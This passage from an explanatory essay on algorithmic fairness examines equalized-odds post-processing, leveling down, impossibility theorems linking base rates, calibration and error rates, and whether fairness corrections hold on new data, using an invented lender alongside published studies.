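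A model trained only for accuracy will ignore the other feature and predict from group membership alone, giving everyone in group 1 a "yes" and everyone in group 0 a "no". It is right 95 per cent of the time. These predictions don't distinguish between people in the same group, so a correction that uses only the predictions has to give everyone the same odds of a "yes", and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. A classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90 per cent of the time.

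The failure comes from throwing information away before the correction. If the model had reported probabilities instead of labels, they would have been as follows:

| Group | Feature | Chance of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99.4% |
| 1 | No | 67.9% |
| 0 | Yes | 32.1% |
| 0 | No | 0.6% |

With thresholds of 80 per cent for group 1 and 20 per cent for group 0, exactly the people whose feature is "yes" get the positive decision. Post-processing then finds the accurate and fair classifier. A customer whose vendor supplies only yes-or-no answers cannot set these thresholds.

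Probabilities do not always solve the problem, however. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit how many features a linear model can use. If the limit is one, training selects group membership, so the score contains no other information for the correction to use. Real scorecards use more features, but lenders that keep a model small so they can explain it face a milder version of the same problem.

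Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be part of training. Their procedure trains a model on half the data under an approximate equal-error constraint, then corrects it by post-processing on the other half. They also proved that finding the best such model is computationally intractable in general, so they proposed a looser criterion, based on correlations, that is practical for linear models. Their examples show that post-processing can fail badly, but not how often this happens on real data.

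### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt investigated this in 2023 by training 11,000 models. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly but allowed other methods to leave a gap. Researchers also often applied the methods to different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model was more accurate.

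Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to separate the effect of a fairness method from the quality of the model. Suppose a model trained with a fairness constraint is 78 per cent accurate and has a gap of 0.05 between groups, while an ordinary model is 80 per cent accurate and has a gap of 0.2. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing takes the constrained model's scores and chooses new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy alone. If this raises its accuracy to only 79 per cent, the ordinary model has the better scores. An engineer can then post-process the ordinary model's scores to a gap of 0.05 and compare the result with the original constrained model.

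Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. Including the four standard models on their own, this made 20 combinations, and they trained each one with 50 different settings per task. Five of the prediction tasks used 2018 American census data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and covered income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these tasks with four racial groups and again with two, and added a smaller medical survey, making 11 evaluation settings.

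In each setting, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one, and post-processed it to meet a range of limits on the equalized odds gap. On test data, this single model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds, while one of the training methods took at least ten times as long as fitting an ordinary model.

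The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method had helped produce the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the method finding more accurate scores, which post-processing could then use. An engineer who wants the best result should therefore include such methods when searching for an accurate model, and choose the error rates last.

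Hardt was testing a method he had helped invent, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results, so others can check them. The study's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. They tested only tabular data, not images or text, and they note that methods such as gradient boosting probably produce scores close to the ideal on tabular data. Results on the medical survey, with about 49,000 records, were also much less certain than those on the census data. And with only two racial groups, the most accurate models already had gaps below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, which left the fairness methods little to correct.

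### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work on tabular data mostly supports Cruz and Hardt. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-based fairness methods into two steps, one that fits an accurate model and another that adjusts its predictions. Applied after training, the adjustment matched the performance of the original methods almost exactly. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tests whether it helps to train models under an equalized-odds constraint and then post-process them, using Brazilian exam data and American income data. The combination usually performed somewhere between the two methods alone, and often brought no further improvement.

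In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) examined a harder case, in which models are trained on synthetic data. Some organizations protect privacy by replacing real records with synthetic ones generated under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can influence the published data. The guarantee requires adding noise, which can make models less accurate and widen the gaps between groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi applied eight fairness methods to three types of classifier on four datasets, at 12 privacy levels, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

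Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by combining its predictive performance with the size of the gap between groups, either in true positive rates or in shares of positive decisions. The best post-processing method beat the best data-changing method in 72.8 per cent of paired comparisons and the best training-based method in 79.2 per cent. The two strongest post-processing methods were equalized-odds correction and a method that changes decisions only for people close to the threshold. They suggest that post-processing did well because it acts on predictions and does not have to learn a fairness correction from noisy records.

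Post-processing had one advantage in the main experiment because the researchers fitted it on real held-out data. The ranking did not change when they used privacy-protected data for that step too. More importantly, they never measured equalized odds in full, because they left out false positive rates. They also compared only two groups at a time. Across all eight methods, fairness corrections on average narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 12 percentage points but widened the gap in accuracy by two.

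A method can do well in such comparisons and still do little to help the people affected. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of adjusting a model's outputs on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicted which students would complete their programmes, so that advisers could contact those at risk. Here a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a student who is doing fine but takes up an adviser's time.

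The adjustments moved these errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favored groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. That is a flaw in how those two methods were set up, and the study covers only one college. But a benchmark that reduces fairness to a single gap would miss what happened to these students. Narla's evaluation across eight domains also found that post-processing could do harm as well as good.

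### Making the better-served group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that fairness methods often achieve equality by leveling down, as the correction did to the lender's group A. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first help black patients by labeling more of the uncertain cases as high-risk, until going further would produce too many false alarms. They can still narrow the gap by relabeling some white patients as low-risk, but then more cancers go undetected and no black patient benefits.

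This tends to happen because fairness criteria require the groups' rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be, and developers choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing decisions about people near the threshold reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's a little. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group's rate would mean changing decisions about people further from the threshold, which reduces accuracy more.

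Fairness reports often leave unclear whether a method helped one group or harmed another. If a developer reports only that the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.1 to 0, either could have happened. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered every group's average true positive rate. Computer vision is one of the areas that Cruz and Hardt left out. Most of these methods change training, so the problem is not specific to post-processing.

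Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as an alternative. Developers would require, for example, a true positive rate of at least 0.8 in every group, so they would have no reason to lower the rate of a group that already meets the minimum. The proposed tool is also a form of post-processing, with a separate threshold for each group. In a demonstration on census income data, it raised women's rate of positive decisions to match men's without lowering men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that this approach typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods do for the same degree of equality. They also plotted the results on the training data, so the demonstration does not show how well the minimum rates hold for new people.

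The table applies these options to the invented lender, which again gains one unit for each repaid loan and loses one for each default. In each pair of rates, the false positive rate comes first.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.7) | 600 |
| Equal opportunity, lowering group A | (0.09, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | 556 |
| Minimum true positive rate of 0.8 | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.47, 0.8) | 517 |
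| Equalized odds at lowest cost | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | 500 |
| Equalized odds with a true positive rate of 0.8 | (0.47, 0.8) | (0.47, 0.8) | 333 |

The objection applies to the equalized-odds correction, which refuses loans to 50 more creditworthy people in group A without benefiting group B. The minimum rate takes no loans away from group A, approves 50 more creditworthy people in group B, and leaves the lender with slightly more profit. However, it does not satisfy equalized odds, because a future defaulter in group B is now more than four times as likely to get a loan as one in group A. Raising both groups to a true positive rate of 0.8 while satisfying equalized odds would cost the lender almost half its profit.

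Minimum rates also make more sense for cancer screening than for lending. A false alarm in screening usually leads to an unnecessary scan. The lender would make 183 extra loans in group B, and 133 of those borrowers would default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. If it used scores instead of labels, it could choose the extra borrowers more carefully, but many of them would probably still default. A lender with a fixed budget would also have to make fewer loans to group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making one group worse off can be justified when a benefit is scarce and the other group gains as a result.

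### Who bears the cost

Hardt and colleagues see the cost of equalized odds as an advantage because it gives lenders an incentive to classify every group accurately. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that classifying a small group accurately is not worth the effort. Creditworthy people in that group are then harmed by the errors and can do nothing about it. Under equalized odds, the lender's profit depends on how well the model works for that group.

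The invented lender shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose better data would make the model as accurate for group B as it is for group A. Without a fairness constraint, profit would rise by 100 units, from 600 to 700. Under equalized odds, it would rise by 200 units, from 500 to 700, because group A's decisions would also improve. The difference is much larger if the lender has 99,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. The same improvement would then raise profit by 100 units without a constraint, about 180 under equal opportunity and 10,000 under equalized odds.

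But applicants bear some of the loss too. In the larger example, 4,950 more creditworthy people in group A would be refused loans until the model improved, and neither they nor group B can collect better data. In Hardt and colleagues' own credit study, creditworthy people of every race also found it slightly harder to borrow. The incentive argument justifies these losses only if the lender then improves its model. Hardt and colleagues report no case of this, and a lender could instead abandon the correction or stop lending in that market.

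Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that making a system worse can be a legitimate way to apply pressure. They give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which responded to a lawsuit over same-sex marriage by suspending all marriage licences until the courts had settled the question. They contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Both places treated everyone equally by taking something away, but only Benton County did so temporarily, with the aim of extending marriage to more people. An equalized-odds correction resembles Benton County's policy only if the organization has a plan and a deadline for improving the model, neither of which the software itself provides.

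The incentive argument is also in tension with Hardt and colleagues' advice to treat post-processing as a last resort. A lender that follows this advice has already run out of ways to improve the model, so the incentive can't prompt further improvements. If the lender applies the correction earlier, the incentive can work, but some people lose loans because of errors the lender could have fixed.

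The argument is weakest for organizations that did not build their own model. The Ontario college in McConvey and colleagues' study is an example of a setting where the vendor chooses the features, the outcome to predict and the training data. Such a college and its students would bear the loss of accuracy from the correction, but the college could not improve the model itself. It could press the vendor only through the contract, by demanding better performance for the worst-served group or by switching vendors.

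## Which other kinds of fairness does it give up?

After its correction, the invented lender also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity. It approves 45 per cent of each group, and 78 per cent of the people it approves in each group repay. It meets both criteria only because half the applicants in each group are creditworthy. When base rates differ between groups, equalized odds conflicts with both criteria and with calibration. Even when base rates are equal, it can conflict with the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

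### What unequal base rates do

Suppose only 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender still has the same corrected error rates in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approved | 450 | 350 |
| Approved who repay | 350 (78%) | 210 (60%) |
| Refused | 550 | 650 |
| Refused who would have repaid | 150 (27%) | 90 (14%) |

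Equalized odds holds exactly, but the share of approvals that are correct now differs between groups. The share of refusals that are correct differs too, and a refusal is twice as likely to be a mistake in group A.

The gap follows from simple counting. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of positive decisions that are right. Out of the whole group, a share p × TPR is creditworthy and approved, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is approved but will default. Therefore

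PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. To raise group B's PPV to 78 per cent while keeping its true positive rate at 0.7, the lender would have to cut its false positive rate from 20 to 8.6 per cent. Future defaulters in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B. Apart from equal base rates, the only exception is a PPV of 100 per cent. A lender that never approves a defaulter has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it turns away many people who would have repaid.

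Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. She found that error rates differed between groups across the range of cut-offs, including the score of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred, so moving the cut-off would not have settled the argument.

Demographic parity fails for a related reason. The share of a group that the lender approves is

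p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

When two groups have equal error rates, the gap between their approval rates is therefore the gap between their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the table, that is 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case approvals are no better than random. Better predictions widen the gap, up to 20 points for a perfect model.

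### Why calibration conflicts with equal errors

The identity concerns decisions, but a similar conflict affects the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) studies three conditions: calibration within groups, and two that adapt equalized odds to scores. These two require that truly positive people have the same average score in every group, and that truly negative people do too. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

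The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of truly negative people and y that of truly positive people, and suppose both are the same in every group. Then each group satisfies

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the equations are

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means every defaulter scores 0 and everyone who would repay scores 1. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, so many solutions are possible. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for choosing among applicants.

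The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's or loan officer's estimates as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero.

Without calibration, a score of 0.7 can mean a 70 per cent chance of repayment in one group and 55 per cent in another, which gives anyone who uses the score a reason to treat the groups differently. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, make this point about judges, who would have an incentive to take race into account when reading a defendant's score.

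### Keeping calibration and one equal error

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of equalized odds can survive if scores must stay calibrated. They measured errors directly from the scores. A group's false positive cost is the average score of its truly negative people, and its false negative cost is the average amount by which its truly positive people fall short of 1. For calibrated scores, the two costs are tied together:

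p × (false negative cost) = (1 − p) × (false positive cost)

When scores are calibrated, groups with different base rates have different ratios of false positive rate to false negative rate, so they cannot match on both rates unless both are zero. They can match on one rate or on a single weighted sum of the two.

The method achieves this by making the better-served group's scores worse. It picks some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose group A has a base rate of 0.5 and a false negative cost of 0.2, while group B has a base rate of 0.3 and a false negative cost of 0.3. Giving everyone in group A the score 0.5 would raise its cost to 0.5, so the share of people whose information the method must withhold is

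(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 1/3

One in three people in group A then gets a score of 0.5, whatever their credit history. The two groups' false negative costs now match, but group A's false positive cost has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 while group B's is still 0.13, so the gap in false positive costs has more than doubled.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted income for men and women. Matching the false negative costs widened the gap in false positives. The method did little harm on a medical dataset of 906 adults, where the middle-aged and older patients already had nearly equal weighted costs. Matching false positive costs was impossible on the COMPAS data, even if every white defendant's score were replaced with the white base rate, because black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher average risk estimate than white defendants as a whole.

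Pleiss and colleagues criticize their own method because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and harms randomly chosen people in the other group. They also proved that no calibrated alternative can equalize the groups' weighted error rates with fewer errors, unless someone finds better scores for the worse-served group. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue both. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) offers a less wasteful option for organizations that can control how much they learn about each person. It varies how much information is collected in each group instead of discarding information at random. For the same total information budget, both groups had substantially fewer errors of both kinds.

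### Similar people, different decisions

Equalized odds compares group averages and places no limit on how differently it treats two individuals. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a common formal version:

difference between two people's predictions ≤ L × difference between their relevant features

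Individual fairness uses a constant L to limit how quickly predictions can change as features change. It is less common in practice because somebody must decide which features are relevant and how to measure the distance between people. If the chosen measure reflects past discrimination, individual fairness can preserve that discrimination.

Group-specific thresholds violate the principle that similar people should be treated alike whenever two people differ only in their group and their score falls between the thresholds. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds uses thresholds of 80 and 20 per cent. It rejects people in one group who have a 68 per cent chance of a positive outcome and accepts people in the other who have a 32 per cent chance.

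Randomization can also treat people within the same group unequally. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their 2023 proposal, illustrates this with the 2003 credit data, using a different scale from the 300 to 850 described earlier. Under the standard correction, a white applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one who scores 25 has a 50 per cent chance, though their risks of default are almost the same. One who scores 49.5 also has a 50 per cent chance, though the applicant who scores 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. Some black applicants have a 97.2 per cent chance, which no white applicant has.

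Their remedy replaces the flat lottery between the two thresholds with a curve. In the simplest case, when the lottery is a fair coin toss, the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at the lower threshold to 100 per cent at the upper one. Small and colleagues also tried smoother curves. Depending on the curve, the white applicant at 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the groups' error rates remained almost equal. Results were similar on COMPAS data with four groups defined by race and sex.

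Accuracy could hardly have changed, because equalized odds fixes each group's error rates, which determine its accuracy. A rule that makes better use of scores within the band will normally need a wider band to reach the same error rates, so more applicants face some randomness. The curves also leave differences between groups in place. Small and colleagues treat people with different protected attributes as too different to count as similar, which excludes the comparison many applicants would care about most. Their proposal is still a clear improvement on the coin toss, because a higher score never reduces an applicant's chances.

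### Do unequal error rates show bias?

Making any of these sacrifices assumes that unequal error rates are a problem worth fixing, which Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) dispute in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that error rates will normally differ when groups have different distributions of risk, even if a model estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same standard to all.

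Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, which is either 80 or 20 per cent, and approves everyone whose chance is above half. In one group of 1,000, half the applicants have the higher chance. In another group of 1,000, only 200 do. The lender approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay in the first group but only 50 per cent in the second, and its false positive rates are 20 and 6 per cent. Yet any two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It arises because error rates depend on how far people are from the threshold, as well as on where the threshold is.

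Equalizing just the true positive rates would be costly. The lender could raise the second group's rate to 80 per cent by approving 480 more people with a 20 per cent chance of repaying, of whom 384 would default. Or it could lower the first group's rate to 50 per cent by refusing about 188 people with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group. They prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if necessary, and apply one threshold to everyone. Wisconsin, for instance, uses separate risk tools for men and women because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

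An error rate can also improve without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could lower a false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates as low-risk. In ProPublica's data, about 1,640 such arrests of black people would have lowered the false positive rate for black people to the rate for white people, but the 805 people wrongly rated as higher-risk would have been no better off.

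The opposing view is that an undeserved penalty is a burden whatever statistical process produced it. Chouldechova, who showed that unequal error rates follow from unequal base rates, did not conclude that they are harmless. Her analysis considers a court that gives a shorter sentence to low-risk defendants and a longer one to high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

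(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (difference in false positive rates)

ProPublica found that 44.9 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. If a low-risk label led to a 12-month sentence and a high-risk label to 24 months, these black defendants would get sentences 2.6 months longer on average than their white counterparts. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people in this position "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova limits the argument to cases where a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a high-risk label may benefit the defendant.

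I don't think either argument settles what an organization should do, but they conflict less than they appear to, because the distribution of risk depends partly on what the lender knows. Of the 800 applicants in the second group who seemed to have a 20 per cent chance of repaying, 160 would have repaid. Better information might have identified some of them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point about information. They describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighborhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated, yet it will refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. A low true positive rate for that group would be a warning sign that a calibration test misses. It would not prove bias, since an honest lender can have the same figures. It would be a good reason to examine what information the model uses,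 but a weaker reason to force the rates to be equal. Their own proposal also depends on accurate outcome data, which they acknowledge arrest records may not provide.

### Settling for approximate fairness

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organizations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if error rates and predictive values may differ slightly between groups, many combinations of rates become possible, even when base rates differ moderately. They confirmed this in experiments on five real datasets.

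Chouldechova's identity helps explain why. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent and the true positive rate is 70 per cent in both groups. If the false positive rates are 12 and 8 per cent, a positive decision is right 85 per cent of the time in each group, so both kinds of fairness are possible if equalized odds is given a tolerance of four percentage points. If the base rates are instead 50 and 30 per cent and the first group's false positive rate is 20 per cent, the false positive rates must differ by more than 11 points for positive decisions to be right equally often in both groups.

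When PPV and the true positive rate are equal across the two groups, the base rates fix the ratio between the groups' false positive rates, but the difference between them shrinks as both rates fall. This fits another of Bell and colleagues' findings, that the criteria can be easier to reconcile when an organization has few loans or interviews to give out. But in the example with rates of 12 and 8 per cent, a truly negative person in the first group is one and a half times as likely to get a positive decision as one in the second. If the decision is a penalty, a tolerance expressed in percentage points can make a substantial inequality look small.

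Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a post-processing method that searches for the best compromise between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance. Jiang and Dobriban's later method is similar, with a tolerance for each criterion. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from such work that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical tradeoffs. That conclusion is reasonable when base rates are close but less helpful when they are far apart.

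### Changing the scores

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to combine calibration with exactly equal error rates. They require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to satisfy equalized odds, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues applied both kinds of requirement to the scores. The decision maker then uses one cut-off for everyone.

The lender in the table above can do this. It gives approved applicants a score of 0.78 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and refused applicants 0.27 and 0.14. These are the actual repayment rates, so the scores are calibrated. Any cut-off between 0.27 and 0.60 reproduces the lender's decisions, with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups. A lender that loses as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan would choose a cut-off of 0.5. If it loses more than one and a half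 times as much, its cut-off will be above 0.60, and it will refuse everyone in group B. The method therefore works only if, in every group, the score for a positive decision is above the decision maker's cut-off and the score for a negative decision is below it.

Scores with only two values per group throw away a lot of information, so Reich and Vijaykumar search for the most accurate scores that still produce the required decisions. They removed the racial gap in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. They also predicted whether people in an American survey could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared applicants with more and less education:

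| Method | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no correction | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, equal opportunity and calibration | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Keeping the scores calibrated did not increase the lender's loss beyond what equal opportunity already caused. Leaving out sensitive features was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

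Reich and Vijaykumar make clear that the method still conflicts with predictive parity. It also moves the randomness from the decision into the score, so two people in the same group with identical records may get different scores by chance. A single cut-off for everyone could make this harder to notice.

### Changing the stakes

Another approach is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models situations in which people choose whether to comply with a rule, such as paying tax, and know that an algorithm will judge them. Complying has a cost, c, which varies from person to person. A favorable decision is worth r, the stakes. Someone complies if

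c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

Raising the stakes or making the classifier more accurate makes compliance worthwhile for more people. An institution can therefore equalize error rates by post-processing and then adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so predictive parity also holds.

The same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups. In one example, the cost of complying follows a bell curve centered on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y, with the same spread. Without incentives, 50 per cent of group X and 16 per cent of group Y comply. If the error rates are 0.7 and 0.2, making a favorable decision worth 2 units to group Y and nothing to group X brings both to 50 per cent. Equal stakes could not equalize compliance, because complying is harder throughout group Y.

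Equal stakes can work when neither group faces consistently higher costs. In a second example, group X's costs are more spread out, and the same strong incentive raises compliance to 84 per cent in both groups. In a third, group Y starts out with lower costs, and the only equal stakes that equalise compliance reward people for breaking the rule. Compliance falls to 16 per cent in both groups, which meets the statistical criteria but defeats the rule's purpose.

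The model suits decisions about continuing behavior, such as tax compliance or eligibility for benefits. It does not apply to a medical diagnosis or a past criminal record, which no incentive can change. Loan repayment probably falls in between, since borrowers can miss payments by choice or because they lost a job.

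## Does the correction hold on new data and after deployment?

An engineer fits an equalized-odds correction to past cases with known outcomes, and the organization applies it to new people whose outcomes it does not know. The hypothetical lender's error rates matched exactly because the calculations treated its 2,000 past applicants as the whole population. A real lender's next 2,000 applicants will differ from the last 2,000 by chance alone. After a few years, applicants may also differ because the economy has changed, and loan officers may have overruled some of the model's decisions.

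### From past cases to new ones

Narla fitted Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer on one set of records and measured the result on another. The study included eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two of them used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. In each evaluation, Narla corrected two or three types of model, which made 21 combinations of model and data. Each combination was tested under demographic parity and, separately, under equalized odds.

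Under demographic parity, the correction narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.2. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Narla therefore advises deployers to measure the gap before correcting it. A very small gap in one sample may be mostly due to chance, and thresholds chosen to remove it can create a real gap among new people.

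The five failures among the large gaps came mostly from how the study measured them. It took the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, even when a group contained very few people. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exclusion removed only 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS test records, but the result doesn't show how the corrected model treats people in those small groups.

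The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' math results. A random forest combines many decision trees and can fit its training records almost perfectly. This one classified every training record correctly, so its scores on those records were a poor guide to its scores on new students. ThresholdOptimizer had chosen its thresholds on the same records, as in Fairlearn's documented examples, and among new students the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla fitted the thresholds on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.007. For the two other types of model, however, holding records back made the improvement smaller in all four comparisons.

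Narla applied these two checks only to the demographic parity results. Under equalized odds, the gap narrowed in 15 of the 21 combinations. Three of the six that got worse were random forests, and the other three were lending models whose gaps had started below 0.1. Of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.1, only four ended below it, and all four used the law school data. Tiny groups distort some of these figures. One COMPAS model had an initial gap of 1.0 with the smallest groups included and 0.296 without them.

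A model can reach parity in a way that harms the people the correction was supposed to help. In data from the online lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The demographic parity correction reduced the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group. The original model had predicted default for under 4 per cent of borrowers, and about 20 per cent actually defaulted.

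Part of this increase came from a change of objective. The original model labeled people as likely defaulters only if their estimated risk was above 50 per cent. The corrected version maximized balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal total weight. Because repayers outnumbered defaulters four to one, a missed defaulter now counted four times as much as a false alarm. With a calibrated score, the best cut-off under that objective is a 20 per cent risk of default, so many more people would have received the label even without a fairness constraint. Narla did not test the new objective without the constraint, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from demographic parity.

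### When only base rates change

A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was fitted on and the one it now serves. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show that equalized odds survives one kind of shift completely. Base rates may change, by different amounts in different groups, as long as people with the same outcome in the same group still have the same mix of features:

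P_new(X = x | Y = y, G = a) = P_old(X = x | Y = y, G = a)

In lending, this means that creditworthy people in group B still have the same range of incomes and credit histories, even if there are fewer of them. The proof takes a few lines:

P_new(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a)

= sum over x of P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, G = a) × P_new(X = x | Y = y, G = a)

= sum over x of P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, G = a) × P_old(X = x | Y = y, G = a)

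= P_old(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a)

The first factor in each sum is the decision rule, including any coin tosses, and the lender has not changed it. The assumption holds the second factor fixed. Every group therefore keeps its true and false positive rates, and if these were equal across groups before the shift, they are still equal afterwards. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) had already listed this condition in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* and credited it to earlier work. Asiaee and Aryan add formulas for how far the other criteria drift.

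Demographic parity and predictive parity drift because, as the previous section showed, both depend on the base rate. If group B's base rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the corrected lender's approval rate in that group falls from 45 to 35 per cent, and the share of its approvals that are right falls from 78 to 60 per cent. If the rule is better than random in both groups, demographic parity survives a change in base rates only when

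(change in A's base rate) × (TPR(A) − FPR(A)) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR(B) − FPR(B))

For a lender that satisfies equalized odds, the two base rates would have to move by exactly the same number of percentage points.

In Asiaee and Aryan's experiments on artificial data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much the base rates moved, while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to over 0.2. Adjusting the thresholds to restore demographic parity raised the equalized odds gap to about 0.15. They constructed most of their test shifts to satisfy the assumption, so these results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often real shifts satisfy the assumption.

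Equalized odds also still holds when the relative sizes of the groups change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon define fairness by this stability in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026). They prove that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity exactly when its overall true positive rate stays constant as the mix of groups changes among people whose true outcome is positive. Before the correction, the invented lender approved 75 per cent of all creditworthy applicants. If group B grew to nine-tenths of those applicants, it would approve only 71 per cent. After the correction, it approves 70 per cent for any mix.

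A rule can stop being sensible even if its error rates stay equal across groups. If the repayment rate in both groups fell to 20 per cent, the lender would approve 140 people who repay and 160 who default out of every 1,000 applicants in each group. It would lose money, and refusing everyone would be more accurate.

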